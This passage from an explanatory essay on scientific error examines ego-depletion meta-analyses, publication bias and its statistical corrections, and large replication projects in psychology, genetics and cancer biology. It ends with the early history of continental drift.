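|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief becomes standard | 1977 | 1977–1980 | 1960s–1970s | 1998–2000 |
| Contrary evidence appears | 1950s–1960s | By 2000 | 1960s (little noticed), 1990 | 2008 |
| Decisive test | None | 2006 | 1990s | 2015 |
| Official guidance changes | 2015 | 2005 | 2005–2006 | 2008–2009 (withdrawn), 2017 (reversed) |
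| Practice changes | Unclear | Unclear | 2006–2018 | After 2017, at an uneven pace |

Correcting the advice on peanuts took about nine years, from the comparison with Israel to the 2017 guidance. Correcting the advice on trans fats took 16 to 28 years from the Dutch trial. The limit on cholesterol in food lasted almost four decades, although the evidence that such cholesterol matters little was older than the limit. Nobody has shown the advice on saturated fat to be an error, so it has no correction date.

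## Willpower experiments and the meta-analyses that supported them

A psychologist can run a willpower experiment in one session with a few dozen students, whereas a trial large enough to settle the dispute over saturated fat would take a decade or more. Psychologists have run hundreds of willpower experiments since 1998, most of them testing ego depletion, the claim that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. In 2010 a meta-analysis pooled 198 published tests and found a clear effect. Groups of laboratories later agreed to publish their results whatever they were, then ran the experiment together and found almost no effect.

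### Radishes, chocolate and the 2010 average

In the first experiment of Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues' *Ego depletion* (1998), people sat in front of chocolates and radishes, supposedly for a study of taste. Some had to eat only the radishes, others ate the chocolates, and a third group got no food. The experimenters then timed how long everyone kept trying to solve a puzzle that had no solution. The radish eaters gave up soonest. Baumeister's team concluded that resisting the chocolate had used up some of their willpower. Other papers have cited the study almost 4,000 times.

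Later experiments mostly kept this form. One group does a task that demands self-control, a control group does an easier version, and then both groups do a different task that also demands self-control. If willpower runs down, the first group should do worse on the second task.

Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled these experiments in *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* (2010) and found an average effect of d = 0.62, with a confidence interval of 0.57 to 0.67. The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. At d = 0.62, the average "depleted" person does worse than about 73% of the control group.

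Hagger (2021) recalls in *Developing an open science 'mindset'* that his own laboratory had trouble producing the effect before he began the meta-analysis. Because so many other laboratories had reported the effect, his team assumed that they were doing something wrong. They pooled only published studies because they thought peer review would keep out poor work, an assumption he now calls naive. This choice also excluded unpublished failures to produce the effect, like those in his own laboratory.

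The team checked for publication bias by calculating a "fail-safe N", the number of unpublished studies with an average effect of zero needed to make the pooled effect trivial. The number was 50,445, and they concluded that so many unpublished studies were highly unlikely to exist.

The psychologists Evan Carter and Michael McCullough, who had also failed to produce the effect, asked Hagger for the data and reanalysed them. An imaginary treatment that does nothing helps explain what they were looking for.

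### How forty false results make a precise average

Suppose many teams test this useless treatment, each on two groups of 25 people. Chance makes the groups differ a little, so the measured effects scatter around zero with a standard error of

√(1/25 + 1/25) = 0.283

A result counts as significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means d = 0.55 or more. About 2.5% of the studies will pass that mark in the expected direction. The part of a normal curve above 1.96 has an average of 2.34, so the studies that pass have an average effect of

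2.34 × 0.283 = 0.66

A small study cannot reach significance with a small effect, so every significant result from a study of this size has to be large.

Suppose journals publish 40 of these results and nobody publishes the rest. A meta-analyst pools the 40, divides the standard error by √40, and gets an effect of 0.66 with a margin of error from 0.57 to 0.75. With 160 such studies, the margin shrinks to between 0.62 and 0.70. All the studies share the selection bias, so adding more only makes the wrong answer look more precise. The 40 results also agree about three times as closely as samples of 25 should, because the significance threshold has excluded every result below 0.55. Birge's measurements of the speed of light agreed too closely in the same way.

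If each team runs one test on one outcome and accepts the answer, getting 40 successes at 2.5% each requires 1,600 studies. That means 80,000 participants and 1,560 studies that nobody has seen, which is hard to believe of a single research topic. Fewer studies are needed if teams measure several outcomes and report the one that worked, or check the data as they come in and stop once the result is significant. As with the streptokinase trials, ten such checks raise the rate of false alarms to about 19%, and half of these point in the expected direction.

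| How each team works | Chance of a significant result in the expected direction | Studies needed for 40 such results |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome, one test | 2.5% | 1,600 |
| One outcome, ten checks | about 10% | about 410 |
| Two outcomes, ten checks | about 18% | about 220 |
| Five outcomes, ten checks | about 40% | about 100 |

The last two rows assume the outcomes are unrelated. Related outcomes give fewer extra chances, so the real numbers would be somewhat higher. But stopping early leaves smaller samples, which makes the published effects even larger.

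Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, cite a survey of psychologists that put the prevalence of stopping early in this way at 72% and of leaving out some outcome measures at 78%. These figures do not show that researchers did these things in most of their studies. Carter and McCullough also describe a simulation by Bakker and colleagues in which the true effect was zero. Publication bias alone produced a pooled effect of 0.35, and flexible analysis raised it to 0.48.

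Of the 198 ego-depletion tests, 151 were significant. If the true effect were zero, teams that ran one honest test each would have needed about 6,000 studies to get that many, and teams as flexible as those in the table's last row would have needed about 380. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2014) disputed Carter and McCullough's first analysis in *It is premature to regard the ego-depletion effect as “Too Incredible”*, doubting that hidden studies or flexible analysis could be so widespread. They were right that hidden studies alone could not explain the literature, but a mixture of hidden studies, flexible analysis and perhaps a small real effect could.

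The fail-safe N is falsely reassuring here. For the 40 imaginary studies it is about 2,200, yet 1,560 missing studies are enough to account for the whole effect. The formula assumes that the missing studies average zero, but their average is slightly below zero because they exclude the 40 largest positive results.

### Funnel plots and a correction

Carter and McCullough first compared the number of significant results with the number expected if the pooled effect were right. Studies with about 27 people per group would then reach significance 55% to 63% of the time, giving 109 to 125 significant results out of 198, but researchers had published 151.

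They then drew a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect size on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise studies at the top. Large studies cluster near the true effect and small ones scatter widely on both sides, so an unbiased literature looks like an upside-down funnel. If small studies with weak results go unpublished, one side of the funnel's wide end is missing, and the published small studies show larger effects than the big ones. The ego-depletion plot had this gap, mostly in the region of non-significant results.

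A method called the precision-effect test (PET) turns the gap into a correction. It fits a straight line through the studies, giving precise studies more weight:

effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

The intercept b₀ is the line's predicted effect for a study so large that its standard error is zero. In the imaginary example, published effects average 2.34 standard errors whatever the size of the study, so the line has a slope of 2.34 and correctly meets the axis at zero. For ego depletion, the slope was 2.72 and the intercept was −0.10, with a margin of error from −0.23 to 0.02.

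If the treatment does work, PET's straight line corrects too much. Large studies of a real effect nearly always reach significance, so selection for significant results hardly affects them, and the relationship between effect size and standard error flattens out as studies get larger. A variant called PEESE allows for this by using the square of the standard error, and for ego depletion it estimated an effect of 0.25. The usual rule is to report the PEESE estimate only if the PET intercept differs significantly from zero. The intercept did not, so Carter and McCullough concluded that the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

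Antidepressant trials offer a rare check on the PET and PEESE rule, because American drug companies must register their trials with the FDA and researchers can therefore count the missing ones. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared 74 registered trials with the versions in journals. Journals had published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the 24 clearly negative trials, they had published three as negative and five in a form that made them look positive. The average effect was 0.31 in the full set and 0.41 in the published trials. When other researchers applied the PET and PEESE rule to the published trials alone, they got 0.29, very close to the average for the full set.

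Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 for four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported nearly half of the trials without a positive result, a large improvement, and the published effect was inflated by about half as much as before.

The correction worked well for antidepressants, but it can fail in several ways. Small studies may find larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as using a more sensitive and more expensive measure. Carter and McCullough tested this by splitting the studies into four types according to the second task. The asymmetry remained in each type, though one had only eight studies, too few for the method. Large real differences between studies also distort the fitted line. About 39% of the variation in the ego-depletion results was beyond what chance would produce, below the 50% at which methodologists urge particular caution.

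A more serious problem for ego depletion is that the estimate at a standard error of zero lies far from most of the data. The middle half of the studies had between 17 and 31 people per group, so their standard errors were between about 0.25 and 0.34. Funnel plots also can't show a bias that is the same in every study. If participants in every study guess the hypothesis and play along, large and small studies err by the same amount and the funnel stays symmetrical.

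Carter and McCullough accepted that their method was new and unproven. They asked for large preregistered replications, in which researchers publicly commit to their methods before collecting any data.

### The replications

Several failed replications came out at about the same time. *Failure to Replicate Depletion of Self-Control* (2014) reported four studies that used the most popular tasks and found no sign of the effect. Hagger, worried about his own meta-analysis, proposed a joint replication to a journal, which accepted the plan before anyone collected data. Chandra Sripada and Daniel Kessler supplied the task from a study that had found an effect of 0.69, according to Discover. Hagger says Baumeister and his colleagues supported the protocol.

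*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) combined results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 people. The estimated effect was 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Even the top of that range is less than a quarter of the 2010 average.

Defenders blamed the first task, in which participants had to follow complicated rules about words containing the letter e. Dang (2016), in a commentary on the replication, pointed out that Baumeister's original version first let people form the habit of crossing out every e, then made them break it, and used text that was hard to read. The 2016 version had only the complicated rules, so it may not have depleted anyone. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs called the project a "Misguided Effort With Elusive Implications". The criticism is plausible, but if the task was too weak to tire anyone, Sripada's study should not have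 found an effect of 0.69 with it, unless that result was a fluke or had passed through the same filter as the rest.

*The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, an essay in the Substack newsletter Unsafe Science, adds that Dang later reanalysed the data and found the predicted effect to the limited extent that participants had become depleted. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because randomisation makes the two groups comparable but does not make people who felt depleted comparable with people who did not.

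Vohs and Brandon Schmeichel, another colleague of Baumeister, then led their own replication (Vohs and colleagues, 2021). It found an effect of 0.06, which was not significant, so sceptics are not the only researchers who have failed to find the effect. The data were four times as likely if the true effect was zero as if it was around 0.30. When they included the participants they had planned to exclude, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, though the data then favoured neither hypothesis. The effect also seemed larger in people who reported more fatigue.

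If the true effect is 0.06 standard deviations, an experiment needs about 4,400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it, but the published studies had averaged 27 per group.

### Where the claim stands now

Ego depletion still has defenders, and some of their newer evidence is good. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020) used a different pair of tasks in 12 laboratories with 1,775 people and found a small but significant effect of 0.10, or 0.16 without the people who may have responded at random. *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (2025) made the first task much harder. Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on an exercise that required them to look away from a flash on the screen, then took a test of holding back a key press. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect was between 0.31 and 0.35 and barely varied between samples.

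That is about half the 2010 average, and the task was far more tiring than eating radishes. Long mental effort therefore probably does impair self-control for a while. Comparing a tired group with a rested one cannot show whether this happens because a limited supply of willpower runs out or because people are simply tired and bored. No independent group has yet published a large test of the new procedure.

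Researchers still disagree about whether ego depletion exists. Baumeister and colleagues wrote in *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024) that the effect's replicability "has now been well established". Englert and Bertrams titled their 2021 comment on the Vohs replication *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*. Baumgart and Rahal write in their open textbook chapter, *Ego Depletion*, that "we cannot be sure whether ego depletion exists or not".

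Researchers also still disagree about unpublished studies. In a second meta-analysis, Carter and others added unpublished work and applied stricter inclusion rules. They found an average effect of 0.43 before correction. According to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*, the corrected effect was near zero for every kind of second task except standardised tests. In *How to Make Nothing Out of Something*, defenders of the effect object that the team discarded most of the published literature and relied on unpublished studies from a small group of researchers. The complaint is reasonable, since a collection of unpublished studies can be as biased as a collection of published ones. Preregistered replications avoid the problem because all their results are counted.

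### Other topics in psychology

Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, asked whether ego depletion was unusual. They found 15 topics in psychology with both a published meta-analysis and a large preregistered replication. On average, the effect in the meta-analysis was almost three times as large as the effect in the replication. Three methods of correcting for publication bias did little to reduce the difference.

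Some of the gap may arise because researchers tend to choose doubtful findings for large replications, and because a replication tests one version of an experiment while a meta-analysis pools many, some of them perhaps better designed. Neither reason explains why the differences ran so consistently in one direction. The failure of the corrections matters as much as the gap, because a reader who has only the published studies may have no reliable way to estimate the true effect. The antidepressant trials may have been easier to correct, since they all tested similar drugs in similar ways.

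### How a false claim becomes an accepted fact

Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modelled scientists who test a claim repeatedly and readers who update their belief after each publication until they are nearly certain that the claim is true or false. The readers use Bayes' rule correctly, but they do not know that negative results are less likely to be published.

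Suppose a test comes out positive 80% of the time when a claim is true and 5% of the time when it is false. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.80/0.05, or 16, and a negative result divides them by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. If scientists run 1,000 tests of a false claim, about 50 will come out positive and 950 negative. If journals publish all 50 positive results, it takes about 89 published negative ones to cancel them, because 4.75⁸⁹ is about equal to 16⁵⁰. If journals publish fewer than 89 of the 950, or about 9%, the average new paper makes readers more confident in the false claim.

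Negative antidepressant trials were published as negative at a little over 10% of the rate of positive ones, which is only just enough to keep readers from drifting toward a false claim. But if flexible analysis raises the true false-positive rate to 25% while readers still assume 5%, the 1,000 tests produce 250 positive results and 750 negative ones, and journals must publish about 59% of the negative results to prevent that drift. AI writing assistants might help scientists write up positive results but not null ones, which would make this harder.

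Stricter standards of proof do not solve the problem. Readers who demand more certainty must wait for more papers, and when too few negative results are published, those papers tend to lead them towards the false claim. In some of the simulations, a stricter standard made false claims more likely to be accepted.

Publishing more negative results as a claim becomes famous helps correct errors. Failed tests attract more interest when the claim is well known. Nissen and colleagues cite a theory in evolutionary ecology that symmetrical animals are more attractive to mates. The first papers all reported strong links, and negative results appeared only once the theory was established. Ego depletion followed a similar course.

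Nissen and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies how science works. It assumes that scientists keep testing a claim until they settle it, whereas real scientists often lose interest and move on. It also treats each claim alone, although a false fact will eventually conflict with others and lead scientists to re-examine it. They say that the model fits modest facts that rest on one or two dozen studies. They don't apply it to the human causes of climate change or the link between smoking and cancer, where huge bodies of research have withstood well-funded opposition. Ego depletion had nearly 200 tests behind it, but nobody with money had a reason to attack it, so the number of studies alone is a poor guide to which claims are safe.

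### The five dates

| Date | Ego depletion (the medium-sized effect) |
|---|---|
| Belief becomes standard | Early 2000s |
| Contrary evidence appears | 2013–2014 |
| Decisive test | 2016, with a second in 2021 |
| Official guidance changes | Does not apply, since no official body had issued any |
| Practice changes | Partly, from 2016: larger preregistered studies and longer tasks |

Carter and McCullough published their first short reanalysis in 2013, and the decisive test followed only about three years later. The 15 years before the reanalysis are harder to excuse, because any group of laboratories could have run a large joint experiment at modest cost. Instead, psychologists ran about 200 small experiments, and journals mostly published the ones that found the expected effect.

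## Failed replications in psychology, genetics, cancer biology and social science

Researchers tested ego depletion and thousands of other claims in small studies, analysed the data flexibly and published mainly positive results. Geneticists, cancer biologists and economists often worked the same way. Their shared error was in their methods rather than in a particular belief, so it could produce false findings on any subject. From about 2010, researchers began repeating large numbers of published studies, and in the largest projects about half or more of the findings failed to replicate. These failures became known as the reproducibility crisis.

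### Two early warnings

In 1959 the statistician Theodore Sterling went through four psychology journals and found that 286 of the 294 papers reporting a significance test, or 97%, had a significant result. Sterling suspected that failed tests were going unpublished, and that other researchers might unknowingly repeat them until one succeeded by chance. He found no replications of earlier work in the journals.

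Three years later the psychologist Jacob Cohen estimated the statistical power of studies published in one journal, meaning their chance of detecting an effect that really exists. A typical study had about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

Psychologists cited Cohen's paper often but went on running small studies. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect (d = 0.2) was 0.24, with no sign of an increase over time. A study comparing two groups of about 80 people has that much power, and it would need about 390 per group to reach the usual target of 0.80. The reviews cover different fields and journals, so power could have improved in one of them, but they rule out a general improvement.

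Sterling's pattern also persisted. In a sample of 200 social science papers from 2009 to 2018, about 90% of the claims were statistically significant.

### Why the warnings changed so little

Statisticians had published guidance for decades, so ignorance alone is a poor explanation for the use of poor methods. Smaldino and McElreath blame hiring that favours scientists with many publications. Newly hired evolutionary biologists at the CNRS, the French national research agency, averaged 22 publications in 2013, up from 12.5 in 2005. Small studies are cheap, and each is another chance at a publishable result. Laboratories that publish more also train more of the next generation, who copy their methods, so poor methods can spread even if nobody cheats.

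Their computer model makes this precise. Each laboratory has a power W, and an effort e that it puts into avoiding mistakes. Its false-positive rate is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

More effort lowers the false-positive rate but slows the laboratory down. Suppose that W is 0.8 and that 100 of every 1,000 hypotheses are true. A laboratory that tests all 1,000 gets these results:

| Effort | False-positive rate | True findings | False findings | Share of findings that are false |
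|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 80 | 180 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 80 | 600 | 88% |

The careless laboratory gets more than five times as many positive results as the careful one, and gets them sooner. In the model, the laboratories that publish the most are the most likely to start new laboratories, which inherit their methods. Over many generations, effort falls and the share of false findings rises. Replication slows the decline in effort but does not stop it.

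Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the model from its written description in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*. The lead programmer did not look at the original code until the new version was running. The main conclusions held, but comparing the two versions exposed a coding error that had kept a laboratory's tendency to replicate from affecting its success. With the error fixed, the simulated laboratories do almost nothing but careless replications for a time, because these are then the easiest papers to publish.

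Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, used their own model to argue that the decline is avoidable. In their model, if laboratories can spend effort on theory to choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true, careful work becomes advantageous again even without replication. Part of the reason is that testing more true hypotheses lowers the share of findings that are false. If half of the 1,000 hypotheses in the table were true, the careful laboratory would get 400 true findings and 25 false ones, so about 6% of its findings would be false.

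Neither model measures what real laboratories do. The evidence for the incentive argument is that statistical power stayed low despite well-known advice to raise it, but a shortage of money could also explain that. The usual checks were certainly weak. Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that psychologists replicate less than 1% of their research, and a leading psychology journal long refused to publish failed replications of studies it had printed.

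### Candidate genes for depression

A candidate-gene study starts with a gene that might plausibly affect a disease and compares how common its variants are in people with and without the disease. Genes account for about 37% of the variation in depression risk, according to twin studies. Many antidepressants act on serotonin, so researchers paid most attention to the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that carries serotonin back into nerve cells. One stretch of this gene comes in a short and a long version.

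Early studies linked the short version of the serotonin transporter gene to depression, but later ones failed to find the link. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that the short version mattered mostly in people who had been through stressful events. This finding could be used to explain away the failed replications, since those studies might have sampled people with too little stress. Other papers had cited the study more than 8,000 times by 2018.

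*The Genetics of Major Depression*, a 2014 review, counted almost 200 genes that researchers had tested. Meta-analyses covered 26 of them and found significant effects for seven. For the riskier version of the serotonin gene, one meta-analysis found 9% higher odds of depression, which was significant, and another found 5% higher odds, which was not.

The samples were far too small for effects of this size. Among 103 studies of genes and environments published from 2000 to 2009, the median sample was 345 people. In a study that size, split evenly between patients and healthy people, even a common variant would have to raise the odds of illness by about 35% per copy to reach significance. The strongest variant in a later study of 480,000 people raised the odds by 4.4%. In the 103 studies, 96% of new findings were significant, but only 27% of attempts to replicate earlier findings were.

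In 2019 Richard Border, Matthew Keller and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder tested the whole approach. They found 18 genes in the literature that researchers had studied at least ten times in connection with depression. They then preregistered an analysis plan and applied it to data from 621,214 people, with between 62,138 and 443,264 in each analysis. Many were participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

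Only one of the 16 most-studied variants showed any link with depression. Each copy lowered current symptom scores by about 1.7%, and detecting an effect that small takes more than 100,000 people. No variant had a detectably larger effect in people who had suffered trauma or poverty. As a set, the 18 genes were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes, so choosing genes at random would have worked about as well as choosing them from biological theories. One gene, DRD2, stood out in one of the two main samples but not in the other.

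Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely to find these effects. Border's team simulated data in which coin tosses replaced half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports. Even then, the samples were large enough to reveal effects of the size the small studies could detect. In the real data, childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by 66%, so the measurements were good enough to find a known risk.

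Depression is still heritable, but Keller says in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019) that very many variants influence it, each with a minuscule effect. Geneticists now look for them with genome-wide studies, which test millions of variants without choosing candidates in advance and usually accept a result only if chance would produce it less than once in 20 million tests.

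### Three large replication projects

**Psychology, 2015.** The Open Science Collaboration, a network of researchers led by the psychologist Brian Nosek, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Almost all of the original results were statistically significant. *Four erroneous beliefs thwarting more trustworthy research* (Yarborough, Nadon and Karlin, 2019) reports that 36% of the replications found a significant effect in the same direction.

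**Cancer biology, 2021.** Two drug companies, Bayer and Amgen, had said they could confirm only 25% and 11% of promising laboratory findings, but they released almost no details. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) set out to test such findings publicly. They planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but finished only 50, from 23 papers, partly because the papers described their methods too vaguely and the original data and materials were often unavailable.

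The 50 experiments covered 158 effects. When a paper had reported a positive effect with numerical results, 43% of the replications found a significant effect in the same direction. If the original results had been accurate, about 87% would be expected to do so. The median effect in the replications was 85% smaller than in the original papers. Animal experiments replicated much less often than others (12% against 54%), which Errington and colleagues attribute to their smaller original effects. None of the original animal experiments reported blinding, which means hiding from researchers which animals had received the treatment.

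**Social science, 2026.** The SCORE programme, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, grew out of a plan to train AI to predict which findings would hold up. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's replications of 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals in economics, education, psychology, political science, sociology and business. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data that the original paper had not.

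Counting each paper once, 49% replicated, with a significant effect in the same direction. Another 40% showed no clear effect, and 10% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63% in education, but education had only 13 papers, and the differences between fields could be due to chance. Success rates also did not change significantly with year of publication.

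Other SCORE teams checked results using the original data. According to The New York Times (2026), researchers re-ran the original code on the data from 143 papers, and about 9% of the results were completely different. For another 100 papers, at least five teams each analysed the data in their own way. They got roughly the original answer about 57% of the time and exactly the same answer a third of the time.

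### What counts as a replication

A made-up example shows why the success rate depends on how success is defined. Suppose the original study found an effect of 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 1.09. A larger replication finds 0.15, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.35. The replication fails if its result must be significant, because its interval includes zero. It also fails if its interval must contain the original effect, because 0.60 is above 0.35. But it succeeds if its effect must lie inside the original interval. It also succeeds if the pooled result must be significant, because pooling the two studies gives an effect of 0.21, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.39.

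The same thing happened in the three projects:

| Definition of success | Psychology | Cancer biology | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication significant, same direction | 36% | 43% | 49% |
| Original effect inside the replication's interval | 47% | 18% | 29% |
| Original and replication significant when pooled | 68% | 62% | 75% |

The cancer figures count positive effects reported as numbers, and the SCORE figures count papers. The New York Times's 39% for the psychology project is the share of replications that the replicating teams judged successful.

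Pooling gives the highest replication rates because it includes the original study, which journals may have published only because its result was significant. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) calculated in *Evaluation of replication success* that if the true effect is zero and the original result was significant, the standard pooling method can give a false positive up to 73% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. They also found that one original study and one replication often provide too little evidence to decide whether a finding replicated.

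Van Aert, who also worked on SCORE, and his colleagues reanalysed 225 of SCORE's study pairs with two pooling methods that correct for this selection. One method found an effect in 59% of the pairs and the other in 73%. Many of the failed replications may therefore have tested effects that are real but much smaller than first reported. The average correlation was 0.30 in the originals, 0.15 in the replications and about 0.20 when pooled. The fall in effect size is a more reliable finding than any of the success rates, because it appears in all three projects and doesn't depend on a threshold for success.

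### Could the replications be at fault?

Replicators can make mistakes or change something that matters. Tyner and colleagues ask how a team should replicate a 2009 study that showed Americans a picture or description of President Obama. The team could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and each choice assumes something about why the original worked.

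The Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues raised this objection to the psychology project in 2016. One original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. Gilbert's team found that 60% of replications succeeded when the original authors had endorsed the plan, compared with 15% of the others. This may show that faithful replications are more likely to succeed, but authors who doubted their own results may also have been less willing to endorse a test of them.

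A later project, Many Labs 5, repeated ten of the disputed studies to test whether poor copying explained the failures. Experts reviewed new versions of the plans in advance, and several laboratories ran each version. The median correlation with the new plans was 0.05, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Poor copying therefore explains little of the failure in those ten studies, where it should have mattered most.

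Chance is also a weak explanation for the SCORE results, because the median replication had more than a 99% probability of detecting an effect as large as the original. But the replicators chose only positive claims, and results selected for being positive tend to shrink when repeated, even in honest research. The cancer project's weakness is that nobody knows how its 143 unfinished experiments would have turned out.

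A successful replication can also be wrong if it repeats a flaw in the original. Replication rates therefore don't reveal errors such as the belief that trials could measure blood cholesterol or extra heartbeats instead of deaths.

### Did the correction spread?

Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) tracked citations to four psychology findings that large multi-laboratory replications had strongly contradicted. After the replications, favourable citations fell slightly and unfavourable ones rose slightly. Most papers that cited the original study did not mention the replication. About half of the papers that mentioned the replication but still cited the original favourably did not defend the original.

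Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared papers from three replication projects and reported that those that failed to replicate had been cited more than those that succeeded, by about 153 citations on average. Only 12% of citations after a failed replication acknowledged it. That gap is fragile because a few famous papers can dominate an average. It may also reflect the appeal of surprising findings, which are less likely to be true. Von Hippel (2022) is a better test of correction because it compared citations before and after the replications appeared, for 98 papers from the psychology project. It found that failure reduced citations by only 5 to 9%, which could be due to chance.

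Candidate-gene research has also continued despite failed replications. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders*, a 2023 study that also found little, cites Border's team in support of abandoning the approach. But *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder*, from 2021, found no link between its genes and depression and still recommended studying them in more detail. In 2026, *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* still reviewed candidate-gene studies, but warned about their small samples.

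Rules that make researchers commit to their plans in advance have had larger effects than published criticism. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Registering trials' planned outcomes became standard in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. Better standard care may have left new treatments less room to help, but this probably can't account for such a large fall.

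In a registered report, the journal reviews the study plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the result. Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. The two groups may have tested different kinds of hypothesis, since many registered reports were replications of doubtful claims.

Preregistration without a journal's advance promise to publish has done less. Van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples but just as many positive results and similar effect sizes. Researchers can write vague plans or depart from them, and journals can still reject null results.

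Even advocates of reform have run into this problem. In 2023 a team that included Nosek reported that findings produced with rigorous methods replicated at a very high rate. The journal retracted the paper in 2024, partly because the team had misdescribed which analyses it had planned in advance.

Incentives have changed less than the rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) plans to fund replications and start a journal for them, according to The New York Times. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of the NIH's institutes, told the newspaper that more places to publish replications won't by themselves make universities value replications when hiring.

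### The five dates

| Date | Small studies and selective publication | Candidate genes for depression |
|---|---|---|
| Belief becomes standard | By the 1950s | 1990s |
| Contrary evidence appears | 1959–1962 | Around 2000 |
| Decisive test | 2015 in psychology, 2021 in cancer biology | 2019 |
| Official guidance changes | About 2005 for clinical trials, mid-2010s elsewhere | About 2018 |
| Practice changes | Partly, from the mid-2010s | Mostly, from about 2010 |

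Psychologists did not run a large test of their own literature until 53 years after Cohen's paper, although they could have repeated 100 studies at any time. Psychiatric geneticists took about 20 years from the first conflicting results to settle the candidate-gene question. They had a better reason for the delay, because the cheap gene-reading technology and very large samples they needed did not exist when the candidate-gene studies began.

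## Continental drift, 1912 to 1968

For about half a century, most geologists believed that the continents had always been roughly where they are now. In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued that they had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. Most geologists rejected the idea, and many Americans called it bad science. Geologists accepted it within a few years in the 1960s, after new instruments let scientists map the sea floor. Like the psychiatric geneticists, they had to wait for technology, but they had also discounted good evidence that was already available.

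### Wegener's evidence

In late 1910 Wegener noticed in a new atlas that the east coast of South America seemed to fit the west coast of Africa. The fit was even better along the underwater edges of the continents. A year later he came across a survey of fossils found on both continents, and in January 1912, after about four months of serious reading in geology, he presented his theory to geologists in Frankfurt. In his four-volume history, *The Continental Drift Controversy*, Frankel counts six major arguments in Wegener's 1912 work.

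Much of the evidence was already familiar. In the 1870s, geologists in Africa and India concluded from fossils that those lands were once connected (O'Hara, *Continental Drift*, 2018). Fossils of the plant *Glossopteris* are found in South America, Africa, India, Australia and Antarctica. Mountain belts that end at one Atlantic coast seem to continue on the other. Fossil corals also occur in parts of Europe and North America that are now too cold for coral, according to *On the origin of continents* in Works in Progress.

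Wegener's best argument came from ancient ice. About 300 million years ago, ice sheets left scratched rock and debris in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia. If the continents had been in their present positions, ice would have had to cover much of the southern hemisphere and reach India, while almost none formed in the north. If the continents are pushed together, the deposits fit under one ice cap near the South Pole.

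Most geologists explained the shared fossils with land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean. Wegener replied that continents float on denser rock, a principle called isostasy, so a bridge of light continental rock could not sink to the ocean floor.

Wegener was wrong about the dates. He thought Greenland had separated from Europe so recently that the two must still be moving apart by about two metres a year, roughly 100 times too fast. An international project measured longitudes between 1925 and 1933 and found no significant movement. Its instruments could not have detected the true rate, a couple of centimetres a year.

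### The forces and Jeffreys's objection

Wegener suggested that two forces moved the continents: a weak push towards the equator caused by Earth's rotation and a westward drag from the tides. Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist, attacked both ideas in his 1924 book *The Earth*. A rough calculation shows why he won that argument.

A continent stands about 5 km above the ocean floor, so its centre of mass is about 2.5 km higher than that of the rock it displaces. Because the Earth is slightly flattened, gravity points in slightly different directions at those two heights, which pushes the continent towards the equator. At its strongest, this force is about two millionths of the continent's weight. If a continent 3,000 km long pressed on the rock in front of it with all of that force, the pressure would be about 1.7 atmospheres, while holding up a mountain range 4 km high takes about 1,100.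 The force is therefore hundreds of times too weak to raise mountains, even before allowing for friction underneath.

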